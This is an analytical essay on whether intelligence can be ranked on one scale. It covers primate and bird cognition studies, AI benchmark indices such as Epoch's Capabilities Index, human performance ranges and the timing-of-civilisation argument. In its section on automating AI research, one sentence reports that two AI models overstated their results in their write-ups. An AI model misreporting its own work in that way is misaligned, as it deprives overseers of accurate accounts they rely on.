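Deaner and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the rankings from 30 experimental procedures. It treats a genus's performance as the sum of a general score for that genus, an adjustment for how well the genus does at that kind of problem, and random error. If primates had mostly specialised abilities, the adjustments would be large, but none differed significantly from zero. The general scores alone correctly ordered the two genera in 194 of 229 comparisons (85 per cent), and adding the adjustments did not improve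 this. The great apes (orangutans, chimpanzees and gorillas) scored significantly better than every other group.

The 85 per cent figure overstates how well the general scores predict the rankings, because Deaner and colleagues calculated the scores from those same rankings. One of the memory experiments also had only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla, and many genera appeared in only one or two procedures, which makes specialised abilities hard to detect. The analysis excluded experiments that found no difference between genera. This makes differences look more common than they are, though it would not make the same genera do best on different kinds of problem.

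The data also supported only a partial order of the genera. Sometimes genus A clearly outperformed genus C, while B, in the middle, did not differ clearly from either. Deaner and colleagues generally ranked these A, B, C, so part of the order was their decision. They claim that one genus can have a broad advantage over another while lacking some of the other's special skills, and they call the idea that all primates belong on one scale "flawed".

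In a follow-up in 2007, Deaner and colleagues compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted the general scores. Grand Valley State University reported that the best predictors were the uncorrected sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, its folded outer layer. This was surprising because many biologists had expected that brain size would have to be corrected for body size. The usual correction is the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its weight. *A farewell to EQ* (2021) recommends abandoning EQ for primates and proposes a much smaller correction, in which a primate twice as heavy as another needs a brain only about 21 per cent larger to match its cognitive ability.

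### Counting clever behaviour in the wild

Laboratory tests may favour animals that are comfortable in laboratories. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) avoided this problem by counting reports of primate behaviour. They searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research for examples of innovation, learning from others, tool use and extracting hidden food, and took counts of deception from an existing collection. They corrected the counts for how much researchers had studied each species, which left 62 species with at least one recorded example.

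Species that scored higher on one of the five measures tended to score higher on the others, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. A single component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, compared with 20 per cent if the measures had been unrelated. The 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent for people, because the method gives a larger share when there are fewer measures. But the correlations are also higher than the 1/3 in the example of ten human tests.

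Related species tend to resemble each other, so the 62 species are not independent pieces of evidence. When Reader and colleagues allowed for this, the component's share fell to 53 per cent. They also removed the great apes, in case observers are too ready to call an ape's behaviour clever, and got equivalent results. That check is less reassuring for tool use, because it left in capuchin monkeys, which are not apes. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins* (2013) reports that capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases.

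The two rankings of primates agree only roughly. Across 18 genera, the scores from field reports account for 36 per cent of the variation in the laboratory scores, or 23 per cent after allowing for relatedness. Both rankings put apes at the top, but they differ lower down. Deaner and colleagues found Old World monkeys, such as macaques and baboons, ahead of prosimians, the group that includes lemurs and lorises, although the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Reader and colleagues found no significant difference between prosimians and either Old World or New World monkeys.

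They were cautious about equating their component with human g, because it describes differences between species, whereas human g describes differences among people. Abilities that correlate across species may not correlate in the same way within them. Suppose larger-brained species are better at both using tools and deceiving each other, but within each species the best tool users are the worst deceivers. The two abilities would then correlate positively across species and negatively within each one.

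Researchers have therefore looked for a general factor within animal species too. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Reader and colleagues report that individual performance was correlated across these tasks, and that another team found the same in chimpanzees across five tasks.

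Burkart and colleagues treat such correlations as only a start. An animal could do well on every task because it is bold, hungry or used to people, so they want independent evidence that a factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. In their judgement, research on rodents increasingly provides this evidence, but hardly anyone had looked for it in primates and birds when they wrote. The case for human g is stronger because psychologists can check test scores against how people later do at school and work.

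The distinction between flexible and fixed behaviour also applies to Kelly's acorn-hiding squirrel. Burkart and colleagues explain that natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for stored food without making it any better at other things. They contrast this with flexible behaviour, and their example of inflexibility is a digging wasp that has to restart the whole sequence of preparing a hole for its larva if it is interrupted. Someone ranking species by general ability can reasonably give little weight to skills an animal can use for only one purpose. The squirrel's success with acorns is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

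### Brain size and self-control

MacLean and colleagues (2014) made the largest attempt to extend such comparisons beyond primates, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two problems. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched an experimenter move it. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across species.

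MacLean and colleagues used the term "self-control" for the ability that both problems measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) welcomes the data but denies that they show how self-control evolved. Many researchers use the term only for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. They use "motor self-regulation" for the more modest ability to avoid bumping into a plastic tube.

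Parrots show that the difference matters. They are as good as great apes and crows at waiting for a better reward, but they did badly on the cylinder task. Their poor results prompted a 2017 paper titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*

Brain size also predicts less than it first seemed to. A new analysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025), finds that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance on the task with the moved food. Brain size was linked to performance among them (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). The analysis included 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three of birds and one of rodents, so it could have missed a real ability in the smaller groups. Still, a correlation that comes entirely from monkeys and apes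 does not justify ranking other animals by brain size.

Some birds do as well on tests as animals with much larger brains. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task, although a raven's brain weighs roughly 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports that small songbirds also did well. This may be partly because birds pack their neurons more densely. Fish have also matched primates on various tests. Larger brains also do more sensing, moving and regulating of the body, so some of the extra tissue may have little to do with solving problems.

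### The ladder of nature

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell warned comparative psychologists about rankings of this kind. Researchers often compared a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey as if they were successive stages on the way to humans. Hodos and Campbell called this the *scala naturae*, the old ladder of nature, and objected that it misrepresents evolutionary history. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats. These animals are all living species on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, so lining them up cannot show how intelligence developed.

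This argument is better than Kelly's because it does not depend on every species being equally successful. It rules out treating a series of living animals as a record of human evolution but, like Kelly's, does not rule out ranking those animals by what they can do now. Both points fit the results of Reader and colleagues, who could rank primates by a general score but found that high scores had appeared independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Capuchins reached theirs on a branch far from the one that led to humans.

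A high rank also does not guarantee better performance on every task. In one of the procedures that Deaner and colleagues used, macaques outperformed all three great apes.

The best-known case of an animal beating people is an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported from Japan in 2007. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals, had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He was right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the university students who tried it.

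But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised the task became as accurate as he was. This removes the clearest evidence that chimpanzees have better memories of this kind than people, although it is still impressive that a chimpanzee can match them. It also shows how easily researchers can mistake a difference in experience for a difference between species, which is a risk whenever they compare animals that lived differently before the test.

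### How far the order reaches

The evidence supports a rough partial ranking of primates. Two very different methods both show that great apes do better than lemurs on a wide range of problems, but the evidence is too thin and inconsistent to rank every genus.

Birds fit partly into this order. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) compares ravens with apes on a broad set of tests, originally designed to compare apes with small children, and finds that they perform similarly. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, describe crows, parrots and primates as having comparable advanced abilities. These results make it hard to rank birds as a class below primates. They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular raven is cleverer than a particular monkey, because equal scores on tests built for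 primates do not show how either would do on tests built for birds.

This method does not work for whales and octopuses. Deaner and colleagues could attribute differences in performance to the mind because their animals had similar senses and hands. A whale cannot reach into a cylinder, and an octopus can explore one by touch with eight arms, so their results would reflect their bodies as much as their intelligence. Choosing tasks that suit them is also difficult. Chollet notes that octopus camouflage is complex and highly adaptable, but people do not regard it as intelligent because it resembles nothing they do. Nobody has given apes, whales and octopuses one broad set of tests that is fair to all three, so there is no evidence for ranking them.

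## Do AI systems line up on one scale, and where do humans fall on it?

AI systems are easier to compare than whales and octopuses, because researchers can give the same written questions to any number of them. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored from 0 to 100 per cent. But each benchmark covers only a narrow band of difficulty. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores would not show which model is better. Easy tests don't separate strong models, because those models all get nearly full marks.

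### One number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked easy and hard benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

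score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. Educational testers developed formulas like this, under the name item response theory, to compare students who had sat different exams.

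Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the formula gives an expected score of 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should get 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI.

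In practice, we work backwards from scores to capabilities. Suppose a model gets 72 per cent on WeirdML and 59 per cent on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone would put the model's capability at 157, and the ARC-AGI score alone would put it at 147. If we keep the difficulties and slopes fixed, the capability that minimises the total squared error between predicted and actual scores is about 148.5. This is closer to 147 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so the same error in capability produces a larger error in the predicted score.

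Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses a Bayesian version of this method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

All the slopes in the index are positive, so the formula assumes that the more capable of any two models has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If the less capable model scores higher on one, the formula can only treat that as noise. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, but they wanted to know how well the simplest version would work.

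On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. The capability estimates also correlated with a measure from outside the data, the time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

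### Where the models disagree

Some of the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Newer models still lead on some tests and trail on others. In figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test, by 69.9 per cent to 61.2, but trailed it on a test of business workflows, by 51.4 to 53.9.

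Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) tested whether such exceptions form a second dimension, using principal component analysis, one of the methods for finding g in people. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks shown, much as g does. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but poor at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

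Not every model had taken every benchmark, so the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were. A larger problem is that the models come from different years. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, but warns that a wide range of release dates pushes these correlations up. If children aged 4 to 16 took a set of tests, all the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. The correlations between benchmarks could similarly show little more than that newer models are better.

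Epoch's analysis describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. This resembles the disagreement between Spearman and Thomson about g. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

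The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. A high index value is a reason to expect success on those tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world it mainly reflects work that developers have already done. Epoch took the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders do not know what is in those data.

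### What a point is worth

The *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record value of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI estimates that the best value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

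These values have no meaning on their own because the scale is arbitrary, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model's score can change when Epoch adds data about other models. Equal differences are meant to be equally impressive, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. If so, the index is what Stevens called an interval scale, like Celsius.

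But the equal intervals come from the formula, not from the scores. Suppose we replace each capability and difficulty with a number that doubles every 10 points, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1. GPT-5 is then at 4 and Fable 5.2 at about 21. If we rewrite the formula to use ratios instead of differences, it predicts the same scores, but steady progress of 14 points a year now looks exponential. Both versions put the models in the same order, and we couldn't tell from any benchmark result which spacing is right.

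Comparing the index with an outside measure makes its points easier to interpret. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Proofs and judgement

A model can score highest on Epoch's index and still be unable to replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

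Models are also weak at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another experienced researcher. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and found scores near chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it.

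With only 92 pairs, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 60 per cent score is therefore only about two standard errors above guessing, and the newer models may be no worse than Fable 5. Their distance from 77 per cent is harder to explain by chance.

But the test favours people in one respect, because Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which removes many of the pairs that people find hard. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither side gave a considered opinion, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, as nobody carried out all the proposals to see which worked.

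Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) avoids that last problem because it measures results. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

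Epoch compared these models with a human method that had worked, and many human researchers given the same task and budget would presumably also fail to match it. The models fell well short of that success, but the result doesn't show that they fell short of an ordinary researcher.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. TASTE fits this description well. Epoch's test fits it less well, because anyone can measure how much a training method helps. It may resemble TASTE in that checking an answer takes a lot of time or money. A program can check a step in a formal proof almost at once, so a model can make a huge number of attempts. A training experiment takes computing time and money, so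 the model's ability to tell in advance which ideas are worth trying matters much more.

If that is right, a single number will be least reliable as a guide to work where feedback is slow or expensive. Such work is also hard to turn into a benchmark, so the index probably gives it too little weight.

### Putting people on the index

Epoch's index ranks only AI models, and adding people to it leads to a contradiction. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. Under the index's formula, a higher score on any benchmark implies a higher capability, apart from noise. People would therefore need a higher capability than these models to fit the ARC-AGI scores and a lower one to fit the GPQA scores, whatever difficulties and slopes the benchmarks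 are given.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates AI systems and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four-ability model predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single-ability model did.

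The names of the four abilities come from the benchmarks. Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles, and agentic capability covers long tasks such as programming. The third ability is scientific knowledge and reasoning, and the fourth covers older question-answering tests that nobody had given to the newest models. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6 per cent and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2 per cent. On agentic capability, the models were about level with skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average adults but not experts.

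These positions rest on little data. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers until the analysts added assumptions. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, so the data did not establish that part of the human ranking. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best models below average adults on fluid intelligence.

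Humans may already have lost their lead on puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September, scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. This matters more than a high score on a test of facts, because Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

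People still do better than AI systems on tasks that seem too easy to test. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a trial in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and played a toy piano perfectly, but no model got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. It is unclear how much of this failure reflects a lack of intelligence. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes from five in ten to ten in ten, without any change to the model. Comparing the intelligence of animals with different bodies is difficult for the same reason.

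So whether the best models are above people depends on which people and which tasks. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, but that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Beyond the experts in mathematics

Open problems can show how far a model exceeds the best people, which exams cannot do because people wrote the questions and know the answers. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the model constructed "exotic"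 spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* explains that the proof fixes the lowest possible exponent at exactly 2.25. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also made with AI and appeared that month.

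Many of the best mathematicians had tried these problems, some for much of their careers, so the results are strong evidence that AI can outperform any individual expert at proving some hard theorems. For matrix multiplication, AI also found an answer many specialists did not expect.

They are weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole. People hear more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it fails to solve, and some famous problems remain open. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December that nobody had settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which theories to build, and proving an existing conjecture does not test that. The comparison shows that AI has passed the top of the human range at one kind of work, but not by how much.

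### Measuring the human range

The Elo system, which chess federations use, rates beginners, champions and machines on one scale. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Epoch's index uses the same curve, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

Suppose a beginner has a chess rating of 600. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2,882, and the strongest programs reach about 3,600 on lists where programs play each other. The human range is then about 2,280 rating points wide, and the programs are about 720 rating points above it. Carlsen could expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games against such a program, while the beginner could expect to score about two points in a million games against Carlsen.

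On this measure, the human range in chess is about three times as wide as the gap between the best person and the best program. The figure is rough because programs rarely play rated games against people, so their ratings may not be comparable with human ratings. The gap between the best person and the best program may also look too small, because very strong players often draw, and even a perfect program can only draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistake.

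Yudkowsky drew the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on his scale of intelligence, but human chess ratings vary widely. Those ratings measure how well people play now, which depends partly on what they have learned. Carlsen was once a beginner too, with much the same brain. People could therefore differ widely in performance but only slightly in their ability to learn, and that ability is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

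Another way to measure the human range is by how long machines took to cross it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected examples in 2020 in a series that includes *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Machines took about half a century to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess, roughly four decades in draughts and more than 30 years in Go. In image classification, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

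How long AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on the skill level at which one starts measuring. Go programs took decades to get from beginner to professional standard. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player by May 2017, so machines crossed the range of professional players in less than two years.

Language models crossed the range of human ability in mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported that OpenAI's best system still got more than 40 per cent of a set of grade-school problems wrong. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The proofs of long-open problems followed in 2026. The whole progression took about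 five years, and the part from exceptional student to beyond the experts took less than a year and a half.

If AI systems cross the human range in mathematics quickly, that doesn't show the range is narrow, because the crossing time also depends on the speed of progress. On Epoch's index, a range of 42 points would take seven years to cross at the rate for models without reasoning, but three years at the rate since September 2024. Companies spent far more on language models in the 2020s than anyone had spent on chess programs, so a short crossing in mathematics could be mostly due to faster progress.

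Comparing how long machines have spent inside and outside the human range deals with part of this problem. The first chess programs played at about beginner level, and programs then stayed inside the human range for about 50 years, longer than they have spent above it. If progress had been steady, this would suggest that the range is wide, which agrees with the ratings. The comparison is harder for language models because spending and methods both changed while the models were crossing the range. Language models also learn largely from text that people wrote, which may help them reach human level quickly but help them less in going beyond it.

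If models go from weak student to leading expert in a few years, people have little time to adjust, whether the cause is a narrow range of human ability or fast progress. But the speed with which AI passes the experts does not show how much further it can go. In draughts there is a known limit. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no future program can beat one that plays perfectly. Mathematics has no comparable limit in sight, since there is always another theorem to prove.

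## Does the timing of civilisation show that humans are barely clever enough for it?

Tests can show whether a person or a machine is better at a task, but not how much intelligence a species needs to build cities. Only one species has built any, and nobody can rerun its history with less able people. The timing argument relies on dates instead, and it has four premises.

1. Ability rose slowly in the human lineage, over hundreds of thousands or millions of years.
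2. A species needs some minimum of ability, the civilisation threshold, to build a technological civilisation.
3. Human ancestors started to build one soon, in evolutionary time, after they reached that minimum.
4. Culture then changed much faster than genes could, so people had no time to evolve much further.

The conclusion is that humans, as the first species to cross the threshold, have only just crossed it.

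How far a species is above the threshold for civilisation when it builds one equals the average speed at which its ability has risen since it crossed the threshold, multiplied by the time since then. Suppose ability rose at a constant rate during the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees. If human ancestors crossed the threshold 12,000 years ago, people are above it by 0.2 per cent of everything they have gained since the split. If they crossed it 300,000 years ago, when the first known *Homo sapiens* lived, the figure is 5 per cent. That is a small share of the total gain, but it could be more than the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein, which Yudkowsky drew as a sliver beside the gap between chimpanzees and people. Humans could therefore be only just above the threshold compared with their gains since the split, but not compared with the differences between people.

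The argument depends mostly on the third premise. People infer when human ancestors reached the threshold from how late civilisation came. They reason that if those ancestors had been clever enough a million years ago, they would have built cities then. This assumes that only a lack of intelligence held them back.

### Versions of the argument

Bostrom called humans the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, on the grounds that they were the first to do so. But the first species to start one need not be barely capable of it, just as the first person to climb a mountain may have been able to climb a much higher one. Bostrom's argument works only if ability rises so slowly that a species starts building a civilisation before its ability far exceeds the minimum needed.

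In an earlier essay, *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggested why nothing else need have caused the delay. He noted that every invention and theory had to come from a human mind, and called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. In chemistry, the rate-limiting step is the slowest one, which sets the pace of the whole reaction. But the fact that every invention needed a mind shows only that minds were necessary, as food was, not that they were the slowest part.

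Reay (2012), in *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a version of this argument from the writer Gwern. If people could have developed civilisation with a lower IQ, they would now face the same problems with less ability to solve them. It is therefore unsurprising that people find the problems of civilisation difficult, because a species that could solve them easily would probably have built a civilisation earlier. But the difficulty of these problems is weak evidence for the argument, because many of them come from people competing with each other, and a cleverer species would have cleverer criminals and rivals.

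The timing argument also appears in debates about whether gene editing could raise intelligence. Some people conclude that human intelligence was probably still rising when civilisation began. They reason that if it had stopped rising long before farming, perhaps because a better brain would have needed too much food, it would be a coincidence that it stopped at a level just high enough for civilisation. This reasoning assumes that humans are just above the threshold for civilisation, which the timing argument was supposed to prove. If intelligence stopped rising well above the threshold, there is no coincidence to explain.

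### Reay's doubts

Reay himself doubted that intelligence determined when civilisation began. He asked what a village needed to become a city, using the example of Ur in southern Iraq, a trading village about 6,000 years ago that later grew to 65,000 people. The main problem was food. A city needs crops that keep for several years to survive a famine, and several kinds of crop in case a pest destroys one. It also needs water and fertiliser to keep the fields productive.

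People solved the storage problem gradually. They used crude stone pits in about 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings with raised floors and sealed pots that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for at least four years. Reay concluded that climate and the local variety of wild grains mattered more to the timing than human technology did.

A commenter objected that Ur only looks like a beginning because victorious empires destroyed their rivals' records. Reay replied that a large, long-inhabited city is much harder to hide from archaeologists. The dispute hardly affects the timing argument, because moving the first city back by a few thousand years makes little difference in evolutionary time.

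A more serious problem for Reay was that the climate had been warm before, between 130,000 and 110,000 years ago by his dates, and nobody built a city then. He thought that a gene which appeared later could explain this on its own. Developing brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which, according to Reay, people originally had to get from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago, the new gene let them make DHA from other foods, so they could move to the drier lands where farming later began.

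The fossils do not fit Reay's explanation. *Homo sapiens* lived in Morocco long before the date he gives for the gene, and had reached what is now Israel more than 100,000 years ago. Both places are far from the lakes of central Africa. Reay also wrote that there was no evidence that human minds changed between the two warm periods, but this is weak support for his view because minds do not fossilise. He granted that a change in intelligence, attention span or the capacity to live in a hierarchy was not implausible.

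The timing argument still fails if we reject the DHA gene as an explanation. Anything else that people lacked in the earlier warm period would explain the absence of cities just as well, whether or not it had to do with intelligence.

### Was intelligence the last thing to arrive?

The timing argument depends on intelligence being the last requirement for civilisation that humans met. A species might also need hands, language, a social way of life, a diet that can support many people, and a suitable climate. If intelligence and these five other requirements were equally likely to come last, the probability that intelligence did is one in six. In the other five cases, human ancestors were already clever enough before they met the last requirement. Their intelligence could have kept rising in the meantime, so the date of the first city puts no useful limit on how far it exceeded what civilisation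 requires.

A species could be clever enough for civilisation long before it builds one if it lacks something else, such as hands. In the comments on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a post about how easily intelligence evolves, one reader pointed out that dolphins cannot build complex tools because they have no limb for fine manipulation. Nobody knows whether dolphins are clever enough for civilisation, but suppose they are, and their descendants evolve hands 10 million years from now. Those descendants might build cities soon afterwards, and their historians could wrongly conclude from the dates that dolphins had only just become clever enough, when they had been clever enough for at least 10 million years. Octopuses have dexterous arms, but another reader noted that they die after mating, so they cannot pass on a culture to their young.

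The one-in-six figure is only an illustration, because some requirements are easier to date than others. Human ancestors walked upright, with their hands free, millions of years before anyone farmed, so free hands were not the last requirement to be met. A suitable climate is a much better candidate, because the last ice age ended shortly before farming began.

The timing of farming also suggests that intelligence was not the last requirement for civilisation to be met. People in south-west Asia and the Americas, who had lived apart for well over 10,000 years, took up farming within a few thousand years of each other. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each population had separately evolved enough intelligence to farm at about that time. It is more likely that their common ancestors were already intelligent enough and that something else delayed farming in both places.

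Defenders of the timing argument can reply that the cold period lasted only about 100,000 years, a short time compared with the millions of years it took apes to become humans. *Homo sapiens* also lived through the warm period before it, and nobody farmed then either, so something besides a good climate must have been missing. If it was intelligence, human ancestors crossed the threshold for civilisation within the last 130,000 years or so, and humans exceed it by no more than they could have evolved in that time.

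This argument is better than the original because it requires only that intelligence was what people lacked in the earlier warm period, not that intelligence came last. But we cannot tell from the dates whether they lacked intelligence or instead lacked language, numbers or know-how that took many generations to build up.

The minimum intelligence needed for civilisation may also depend on the conditions. A cleverer species might have managed to farm in a worse climate, or with fewer people to share the work of inventing. If so, humans could have been below the minimum for the ice age but well above the minimum for the warm period that followed.

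On this view, the long wait does show that people were not clever enough to overcome all the obstacles they faced earlier. Even this conclusion assumes that they would have wanted to farm. Reay notes that hunter-gatherers seem to have eaten better than the first farmers, so people who understood how plants grow might have had no reason to plant them.

### Whose intelligence has to reach the threshold?

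In the timing argument, a species has one level of ability, but people differ, and civilisation may depend more on some of them than on others. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that only people at least four standard deviations above the average, about one in 31,600, could invent farming. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, the same ability is only three standard deviations above it, and about one person in 740 has it, which makes potential inventors about 43 times as common.

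A population 43 times as large would have the same number of inventors without any change in people's brains. If rare inventors matter most, civilisation could therefore have come late because there were too few people, rather than because the typical person was too dull. Copying a plough also takes less ability than inventing one, so most people could be well below the level needed for invention and still live in a civilisation.

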